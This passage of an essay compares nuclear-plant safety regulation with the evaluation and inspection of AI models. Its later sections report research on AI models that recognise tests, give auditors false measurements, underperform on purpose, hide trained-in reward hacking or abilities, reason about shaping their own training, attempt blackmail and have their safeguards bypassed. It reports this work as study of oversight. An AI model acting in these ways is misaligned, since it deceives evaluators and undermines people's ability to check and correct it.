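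Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. In the original paper, they had acknowledged that the programs were short, that the experiment covered only one problem, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that voting might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

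Better programs might fail more independently, but Butler and Finelli show why testing could never establish this for very reliable ones. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent, yet a tester could run the system for 100 years and probably never see one.

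*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote the launch program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs that followed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

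The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and they made it in all three languages. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had already suggested that small differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

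Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single version would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three versions failed on each of those inputs.

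### What Britain accepted at Sizewell B

Sizewell B began producing power in 1995. Its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down and starts the emergency cooling, runs on about 100,000 lines of code. According to *Sizewell B* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the nuclear inspectorate would not let the plant use the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted proof of excellent workmanship, an independent assessment of the design and thorough testing.

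Nuclear Electric originally needed the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Its evidence included intensive testing and a huge analysis of the code by a tool that looks for errors without running the program. But some of the more complex code defeated the tool, and the tests were not statistically representative of real demands. Littlewood reports that experts agreed the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times worse than the target. A second look at the safety case for the whole plant found that this was enough. (Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing after licensing.)

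The plant didn't depend on the software alone, so there was a case for moving the target beyond making it fit the evidence. The plant also has a much simpler protection system, wired without a computer. A minister explained in Hansard (1989) that the computer would protect against all faults and the simpler system against the "less unlikely" ones. The arithmetic supports this arrangement. If the computer fails once in 1,000 demands, a fault that happens every ten years will go unanswered once in 10,000 years, which is too often without a backup. A fault that happens once in 10,000 years will go unanswered once in 10 million years, even with the computer alone.

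The backup's simplicity matters as much as its difference from the computer. A program of 100,000 lines almost certainly has bugs, so its owner can claim only that it fails rarely. A simple circuit might have no design faults at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the circuit has one, and that a faulty circuit would always fail when the computer did. Then, leaving aside broken parts:

P(both fail) = P(computer fails) × P(circuit has a design fault)

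If the computer fails once in 10,000 demands, this gives a one in a million chance of failure per demand. Showing that directly would take 4.6 million tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that whether the circuit has a fault is unrelated to how often the computer fails. Littlewood finds this far more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, and the Knight-Leveson experiment makes that hard to dispute.

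Britain still works this way. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a robust case for something better, a company may claim only that the system fails in about three in ten demands. If several different systems perform one of the most important safety functions and one of them uses a computer, at least one of the others should not. In a later assessment of a reactor design whose computer platform had significant shortfalls, ONR accepted a hardware-based backup as different enough from the main system.

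### The American rule on shared bugs

The NRC reached a similar position without putting a number on software reliability. Under a 1993 policy, a company that wants a digital safety system has to assume that a bug disables every copy of it just as an accident begins. The company must show that the plant would still cope with each accident in its licensing analysis. Because the coincidence is unlikely, it may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. If the plant would not cope, the company has to add a backup that does the same job and that the same bug is unlikely to disable. Operators must also have controls that let them start the most important safety functions by hand without relying on the computer.

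This was expensive, and many American plants kept their old analog equipment for decades. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners expanded the policy. Companies can still follow the old rules, or they can use PRA to argue that a shared bug would add so little risk that a weaker backup, or none, is enough.

The new route seems to require the probability of the bug, which nobody knows. An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by assuming that the software always fails. If an accident begins once in 1,000 years and the plant's other equipment fails to handle it once in 1,000 times, even useless software would add only about one core damage accident per million years, which is around the level the NRC considers very small. If the result is much higher, the argument depends on how reliable the software is, and the company needs a probability that nobody else has managed to estimate.

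### Machine learning inside nuclear plants

In 1998, British nuclear advisers warned in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield) that neural networks can behave unpredictably and make recommendations that are hard to check. They advised against using these networks in systems that must be highly reliable.

Regulators are now more open to AI, but they still have the same underlying concern. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear work. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that these cover managing an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and how autonomous it is. By that standard, a tool that searches old maintenance manuals needs much less scrutiny than one that moves control rods. The regulators didn't expect AI-specific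 nuclear standards to be ready soon, so they recommended starting from existing nuclear standards. They called AI's rapid pace "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow, methodical approach to change.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI also sorts systems by their level of autonomy, from software that gives a person information to machines that act with no human involved. Stephen Saunders reports in a Fierce Network column that the agency is now funding research on how to test AI systems, protect them from hackers and find gaps in the NRC's rules. Saunders had argued for two years that the NRC was wrong to treat AI as just another piece of software. He also reports that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by about 8%.

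American plants have reported mostly advisory uses of AI, and no American power company has reported letting a machine-learning system decide when to shut down a reactor. The Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI system in 2024 to search its documents, and other plants use machine learning to sort the problem reports that workers file. In Canada, Ontario Power Generation has a chatbot called ChatOPG. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) also lists research on designing reactor cores, planning maintenance and running reactors with few or no operators.

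Whether software advises or controls depends on what people do with its advice. If it gives a report of a cracked weld a low priority and nobody checks, that ranking has in effect delayed the repair. Verma and Williams worry that everyday use of generative AI could make nuclear workers less rigorous in ways that nobody records. A regulator can approve a system as an adviser and find a few years later that staff no longer read the original reports.

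### When the learned system is the whole product

Nuclear regulators couldn't measure how reliable complex software was, so they kept it as simple as they could, limited what it did, or backed it up with a simpler system. Reactor software guards against a hazard in the fuel, whereas a general-purpose AI model can itself be the hazard and is also the product its developer sells.

An advanced AI model can't be simple, because nobody knows how to get such broad abilities from a simple system. A hospital that uses the model only to sort letters can limit what it does, but the developer can't impose the same limits on every customer.

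A simple backup is more promising, but it needs something simple to measure. At Sizewell B, the wired circuit can respond when a reading passes a set limit. People can ask for help with a biological weapon in countless ways, and a backup that recognized all these requests would have to understand language. That would make it another learned model, with the problem of shared mistakes that Ron and colleagues found.

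Some harmful actions are easier to recognize than harmful requests. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. An ordinary program could block any payment above $1,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list. This would work no matter how badly the agent reasoned, but the agent could still pay a false bill for $900 from an approved supplier. A backup like this also needs a safe action to take. A reactor can shut down when its protection system is in doubt, and a chatbot can stop answering without hurting many people. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could cause harm.

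Mathematical proof can't fill the gap either. Littlewood points out that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Proofs about software have become much easier since Littlewood wrote, but someone still has to specify what to prove. An engineer can specify that the reactor must shut down above a certain pressure, but nobody has written an equally exact rule for when an AI's answer about chemistry becomes dangerous.

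AI companies can run tests more easily than reactor owners can. A company could run 46,000 conversations in an afternoon. But if its model handles a billion requests a day, the company would need 4.6 billion tests without a failure to be 99% confident of no more than one failure a day on average. Someone would have to judge every answer, and the tests would have to resemble real use, including the requests that attackers would choose. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the company would have to restart the count each time it updated the model.

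Everyday use of an AI model provides evidence much faster than running a reactor could. A popular model may face more demands in a day than protection systems would over the lifetimes of all the reactors ever built. A company can measure the rate of common and visible failures, such as invented quotations, quite precisely and watch it change, but it can't do this for rare catastrophes.

ONR's default for unproven software would be a useful starting point for AI. A regulator could assume that a model's training to refuse dangerous requests fails three times in ten unless the developer shows otherwise, and then ask whether the other safeguards would be enough. For an agent that books business travel, a spending limit and a cancellation policy might be enough. For a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, the answer would depend on the developer's filters around the model and on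 whether laboratories check their customers' DNA orders, which the developer doesn't control.

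## Inspecting a plant and inspecting a model

A reactor license describes a plant down to the thickness of the vessel and the distance between cables. Regulators send inspectors to check the plant itself, because the calculations behind the license are of little use if the builders departed from that description or the steel has thinned since.

### Checking the plant against the paper

Since 1970, federal rules have required a quality-assurance program for every part that matters to safety. Much of the program is record keeping. The plant's owner should be able to produce, for example, the mill's test results for the batch of steel in a length of cooling pipe, the welder's qualifications and the X-ray of the weld.

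Missing records can keep a nuclear plant from opening. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which its owners described as almost finished, because of widespread failures in quality assurance. Many of the welds may have been fine, but nobody could prove it, and the owners eventually converted the plant to burn coal.

At newer plants, the license contains a checklist. Each entry states a promise about the design, the test that will check it, and the result that counts as a pass. The checklist for Vogtle Unit 3 had nearly 400 entries, and the company had to satisfy all of them before it could load fuel. In 2021, NRC inspectors found safety cables there running too close together, and the company had to redo the work. The same weakness had let one fire do so much damage at Browns Ferry.

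Steel changes once a plant is running, so owners re-examine the reactor vessel and the most important welds on a schedule that usually spans ten years. A technician sends ultrasound into the metal, and the echo from a crack shows how deep it is. The technician compares that depth with the largest flaw the engineering code allows. Many vessels also hold small samples of their own steel, placed where they receive more radiation than the wall does. Every so often the staff take one out and break it to learn how brittle the wall will be years later.

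The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant. Its rules require the owner to give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid plant staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived.

The inspectors' findings go into the Reactor Oversight Process, which the agency adopted in 2000. NRC's *ROP Framework* divides safety into seven areas, such as preventing upsets and keeping the barriers around the fuel intact. Every three months the owners report figures like the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors check those reports and examine whatever the figures don't cover. Each result gets a color, from green for normal through white and yellow to red, and a plant with worse colors gets more inspections. The NRC publishes nearly all of this, apart from security details.

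These checks work because a written standard sets the maximum allowed depth of a crack and an instrument can measure how deep the crack is. It also helps that measuring a crack does not change its depth.

### The hole in the vessel at Davis-Besse

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve stuck open in 1977, had a steel lid more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes passed through the lid, most of them for control rods. The cooling water inside contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks out and stays wet.

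In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube when their machine shifted and the tube tipped over. Sound steel would have held it upright. The workers cleared the acid crystals off the reactor vessel's lid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. According to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the acid had gone through all of the ordinary steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was meant to resist corrosion, not pressure.

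*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the congressional auditors at GAO, lists many signs of the leak. The unexplained loss of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. A faulty valve accounted for much of this, but after the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired it in 1999, the loss was still at least 0.15. Boric acid coated the air coolers inside the containment building so often that the staff cleaned them 28 times in under three years. It also clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters collected rust.

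The leak rate was within the rules, which allowed plants to lose up to one gallon a minute without explanation. FirstEnergy later estimated that the tube beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. The resident inspectors knew about the acid and the rust but didn't recognize their significance. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of them photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember this, and told GAO that the photographs would not have seemed important at the time. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole.

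Meanwhile, a plant in South Carolina had found dangerous cracks in similar tubes. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled at the end of March. NRC staff thought FirstEnergy's plant was probably leaking already, in violation of its license, and they drafted an order to close it. But the agency believed it needed proof of a leak, which it could get only by closing the plant and looking. The two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown, partly because of a risk estimate that GAO's consultants found badly flawed. Even that estimate put the risk above the level the NRC generally accepts.

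NRC analysts later estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from mid-February. If the lower figure was right, waiting until FirstEnergy's preferred date would have left about two weeks before the lid failed.

The extension was a bad decision, but a small part of the failure. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and someone could have found it at an earlier refueling by cleaning the lid and inspecting it properly. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy had put off changes that would have made this easier, mainly because of the cost. French plants had to remove the insulation and examine these tubes every time they refueled.

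A plant's owner can deliberately mislead inspectors, even though the steel they inspect can't. FirstEnergy paid $28 million after admitting that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the plant's safety, and a jury convicted two of them. Repairs and replacement power during the two-year shutdown cost about $640 million.

After this, the NRC ordered regular examinations of vessel lids. In 2010, one of these examinations found new cracks in the tubes at Davis-Besse, and NRC staff concluded that without it the plant could have ended up in a similar position.

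### What an inspector could check about a model

An inspector with access to a model's parameters could begin by comparing the hash of the model a company tested with the hash of the model it runs, a more exact check than any reactor inspector can make. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single parameter changes the code completely. If the two hashes match, the models are identical.

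A customer who reaches a model over the internet can't do this. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the output of Meta's open-weight models on 31 commercial services with that of the versions Meta had released. Eleven differed measurably, perhaps because the services had compressed the models to save money.

An inspector could also check how a developer built the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in data centers would save occasional snapshots of the parameters during training. An inspector would later pick two snapshots, rerun the training between them on the data the company said it had used, and check whether the first turned into the second. This would be like checking the welder's records, but it works only if the inspector knows where the chips are. Outsiders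 can already find large data centers in satellite images and estimate their power use from their cooling equipment, but they can't tell from this what the chips are computing.

These checks can establish that a company has the model it says it has, but not that the model is safe, because the inspector has nothing like Vogtle's checklist. Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, but nobody can turn an instruction not to deceive people into an allowed range for any of the model's parameters, the way engineers turned the need for strong welds into a maximum crack depth.

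### What interpretability has found

A trained model has no equivalent of a plant's design drawings, so interpretability researchers try to work out its mechanisms by studying the model itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active inside the model, followed by one for Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

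They also found that the model added numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it gave the standard explanation taught in school, carrying the one, so an inspector who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about the method the model used.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were fairly short and covered only part of what the model does, and even the successful explanations left out much of the calculation.

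Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a planted problem in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the automated graders used in training, and not to disclose this. Three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the problem, while a fourth team that could only talk to the model failed. This is good evidence for giving inspectors more than chat access, but weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because searching the training data also helped a great deal.

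Other results have been disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, were worse at spotting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical method. The team decided to put less work into the tool.

Interpretability has played some part in at least one model release. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal patterns that were active when the model seemed to recognize an artificial situation. Its researchers suppressed those patterns and repeated the safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some tests, but Anthropic still judged it safe enough to release.

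It is hard to know how much this experiment proves. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Britain's AI Security Institute repeated it on the open-weight model GLM-5 and found that changing patterns unrelated to tests, such as one about where to place a book, had just as large an effect on how often the model tried blackmail. If so, a change in behavior after the adjustment may show only that someone disturbed the model.

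Interpretability is probably more useful today for raising alarms than for approving models. OpenAI's monitors already read internal activity during training, and an alarm can be useful even if it misses a lot. To approve a model, an inspector would have to be confident that the unexplained part, which is still most of the model, contained nothing dangerous. The public accounts of why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra describe its behavior in tests, not anything researchers found in its parameters.

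### Models that recognize a test

Inspectors who can't interpret a model's internal workings can still test it, but models can often distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

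Recognizing a test also affects how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and experiments showed that this reasoning itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

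Apollo had the same difficulty with Anthropic's models. In 58% of Apollo's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included a remark that it might be in a test, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. When Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo expected to learn little without new experiments, which would have taken too long.

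These percentages cover only what models write down. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in exam questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. A model might also recognize a test without writing that down.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes two other ways a model can make an inspection unreliable. GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation in a made-up scenario. It also sometimes did badly on purpose so that its testers wouldn't remove its abilities. It deceived less often than o3.

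A model that recognizes a safety test may still behave badly in it. OpenAI researchers describe how a model could correctly work out that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that passing means following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of one stage of training, OpenAI's models reasoned so elaborately about how people would grade them that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

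In October 2026, Apollo reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) that this Chinese open-weight model occasionally reasons about how its present actions might change future models through training. For example, it might avoid a bad action because training could reinforce it. The model reasoned this way unprompted, in scenarios with no mention of training.

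GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals its developers would want, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. The researchers say only that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons this way, not how often. Højmark and Newman guess that the behavior grew out of the model's habit of working out what would earn a reward. They want developers to look for it throughout training, because a model that had succeeded in protecting its goals might look fine at the end.

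Test recognition can greatly weaken the evidence from testing. A program that passes 46,000 realistic tests in a row probably fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 99% of them. Only about 460 of the tests are then informative, and passing those supports a claim of no more than one failure in 100 demands. If the model recognizes 58% of the tests, the supported claim is about one in 4,200. If it recognizes every test of a certain kind, passing any number of them gives no evidence about how it behaves in the real situations they imitate.

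Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar with much simpler software, which detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on the road. In 2025 OpenAI tried a rough equivalent of that road test for AI, taking real ChatGPT conversations with the personal details removed and having a new model write the next reply. Models mistook these conversations for tests much less often than they recognized ordinary tests. The method is good at finding everyday faults, but few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to sabotage research or copy itself to another computer.

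### Who gets to look

Outside testers used to see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Tests at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, for example, which happened much earlier in development. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model.

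Developers in the United States can choose whether to give the federal government access to their models. A June 2026 executive order asks them to provide access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. CBS News reported that the White House had finalized its model-testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

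Anyone with enough computing power can inspect an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and got around its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple methods. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, so it is useful that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and published its own assessment.

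For closed models, the best access so far has come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced pilots with four groups. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests detect things like deception. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

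This is an advance, because these groups can see partly trained models and training records that outsiders hardly ever saw before. But they still have much less access than an NRC inspector. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the evaluators can read internal staff messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

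OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affected its conclusions, which is a valuable right. It has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". (Some people want federal examiners inside AI companies instead, with access that the company can't negotiate.)

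More access would help evaluators, but they also need to agree on what they are looking for. The inspectors at Davis-Besse could go almost anywhere and still didn't know what the rust meant. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer should be able to make: that training didn't reward the model for undermining its developers' control, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during the company's internal use, and that someone would have noticed if it had reasoned about trying.

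For loss of control, these claims are the closest thing yet to Vogtle's checklist. Each specifies something to check, and evidence could show that it is false. But Vogtle's list also gave the test and the passing result for every entry. Nobody can yet say how many transcripts an evaluator must read, or how good the monitors must be, before the fourth claim counts as proved.

### What exact copies are good for

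Models are easier to inspect than reactors in some ways. The NRC had trouble getting proof of a leak at Davis-Besse because looking for one meant shutting down the plant. A developer can give inspectors a copy of a model while the original keeps running. The inspectors can run the same scenario 10,000 times, or change one word and run it again, without exposing anyone to radiation.

Inspectors can also run tests on a copy of a model that would ruin the original. Reactor engineers have only a few steel samples to break, but an AI inspector can make as many copies as the computers can hold. Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2025) used this approach in a contest where one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably by questioning the models or reading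 their internal activity. A short round of training on correct answers brought the hidden abilities back, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, which caused false alarms.

Copies of a model don't by themselves stop it from recognizing tests, because every copy recognizes the same ones. If the model recognizes a test, running that test 10,000 times measures very precisely how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. Copies help much more when inspectors use them to vary the test until the model no longer recognizes it, or to find out which detail revealed that it was a test.

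The most useful copies of a model may be those saved throughout training, because the developer can test each one to see when a bad tendency appeared. Investigators at Davis-Besse had to work out from rust and filter records when acid had started corroding the reactor's lid. Højmark and Newman recommend testing saved versions to trace the reasoning they found in GLM-5.3, and METR's pilot at OpenAI includes access to saved versions.

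Storing 1,000 intermediate versions of a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $40,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, since each version takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief could steal any of these versions, so a company would have to guard the archive as carefully as the finished model. Reactor owners have to keep many of their construction records for as long as the plant exists, and regulators could reasonably ask AI developers to keep the saved versions for at least as long as the model is in use.

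## Known operators, controlled materials and shared experience

Regulators can make a company keep records and admit inspectors only if they know the company exists. They nearly always know who operates a power reactor, because it is very hard to build or fuel one without many people noticing.

### Why nobody has to search for power reactors

IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026) listed 415 working reactors in 31 countries in January. The United States, China, France and Russia had 245 of them. NRC figures from early 2025 show 94 American reactors on 54 sites, belonging to 21 parent companies. Constellation operates 21 of the 94. NRC's public *List of Power Reactor Units* gives each reactor's license number, operator and location, and places the Perry plant 35 miles northeast of Cleveland.

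Palisades in Michigan may soon be the 95th operating reactor in the United States. Its owner, Holtec, is trying to restart it after a permanent shutdown, which nobody in the country has done before. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that Holtec started loading fuel at the end of August. In September, Holtec announced a pause because one fuel assembly had tilted, the kind of problem few industries would announce publicly.

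A reactor is also slow and expensive to build. Construction may take five years or more, according to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The two newest reactors at Vogtle took over a decade and cost more than $30 billion. A finished power reactor has to be connected to the grid so its owner can sell the electricity.

The NRC licenses just nine active fuel facilities, and only one of them enriches uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 to the level a light-water reactor needs. More than 300 license holders report their nuclear material to a national database. At least once a year, each one checks its stock against its records of everything it has bought, sold and shipped.

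A company that wants to sell electricity would gain nothing by hiding its reactor. Countries have built secret reactors, though. Syria had nearly finished one in the desert when Israel bombed it in 2007, but that reactor had no power lines and was apparently meant to make plutonium for weapons.

### Companies that inspect one another

Because there were so few operators, they could also police themselves. Within two months of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, nuclear executives decided they needed a way "to help each other focus on safety", as one of them later told the NRC. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to it.

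Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why competent companies agreed to this. Before Three Mile Island, safety practices were often appalling, and the well-run utilities had no say in how the others behaved. After the accident, they saw that the public and Congress would not distinguish between good and bad operators. Another accident at a badly run plant might close even the best plants, so each company was a hostage of all the others. Bhardwaj has applied this idea to AI companies.

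An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. Around 2010, a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks at each site every two years, and INPO gave the plant a numerical grade. The inspectors from other plants knew what to look for because they did the same jobs at their own plants, and they took ideas back with them. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, counts 300 INPO employees today and about 60 people on loan.

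INPO can't fine anyone or take away a license. It relies on chief executives not wanting to be embarrassed in front of their peers, and sometimes this is enough. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

INPO criticized Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's directors that its management needed major changes, and its two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the NRC had used its power to close the plant.

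INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that workers will speak openly, but this also prevents the public from checking the reports. A watchdog group sued for copies of INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992.

Ellis (2015), a former president of INPO, reports in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that the typical plant went from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO was only partly responsible, because the NRC was tightening its rules and risk studies were improving maintenance over the same period. Fewer shutdowns also save money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

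The arrangement may be weakening. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactor designs had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, although others were considering it. Many of these companies are startups that have never run a reactor. The NRC's chairman has justified plans for fewer government inspections partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Ho Nieh called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

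### Who pays when a reactor fails

American reactor owners also share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains, an owner buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, every owner in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer a "self-insurance system". With 95 reactors in the pool (one closed reactor still participates), it comes to

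95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

A surcharge of up to 5% brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Constellation and the co-owners of its plants could owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, argues that this shared layer of insurance gave every operator a strong reason to monitor the others. The timing suggests that it had a smaller effect. Congress created the layer in 1975, when an owner's contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, but the utilities didn't start inspecting one another until after Three Mile Island. The fear of losing the whole business probably motivated them more than the contribution they might owe.

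Insurance on the plants themselves is more closely tied to how well a company runs them. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of coverage at each site to pay for cleaning up after an accident. Only one insurer, which the utilities own, provides this coverage, and it takes INPO's grades into account when it sets prices.

Price-Anderson also protects the industry by capping what the companies owe. Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident. But compensation for Fukushima has passed ten trillion yen, several times what the American pool holds. If an accident of that size happened in the United States, Congress would have to decide who paid.

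A similar pool for AI would need identifiable members and a way to trace damage to one of them. This is feasible when a company's agents attack someone from the company's own data center. If criminals use a downloaded model, the victim may never learn which model it was, and the criminals won't have paid premiums.

### One plant's broken part, every plant's test

On February 25, 1983, the protection system at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey sent a signal to shut the reactor down, but the two circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier without anyone noticing.

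The cause was a small, badly maintained part inside the breakers. The NRC told other plants with the same model to test theirs that same day. Within two weeks, staff at San Onofre in California found that breakers from a different manufacturer could also stick, so the NRC extended its demands to those too. The failure at one plant had revealed a problem at several others before it could hurt anyone.

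Reporting rules let operators learn from events at other plants. An American plant must telephone the NRC within one to eight hours of a significant event, depending on its seriousness, and usually has 60 days to send a written report explaining the cause and the repair. Most of these reports are public. INPO looks through them for lessons and sends those to its members, and a sister organization does the same for more than 430 reactors worldwide.

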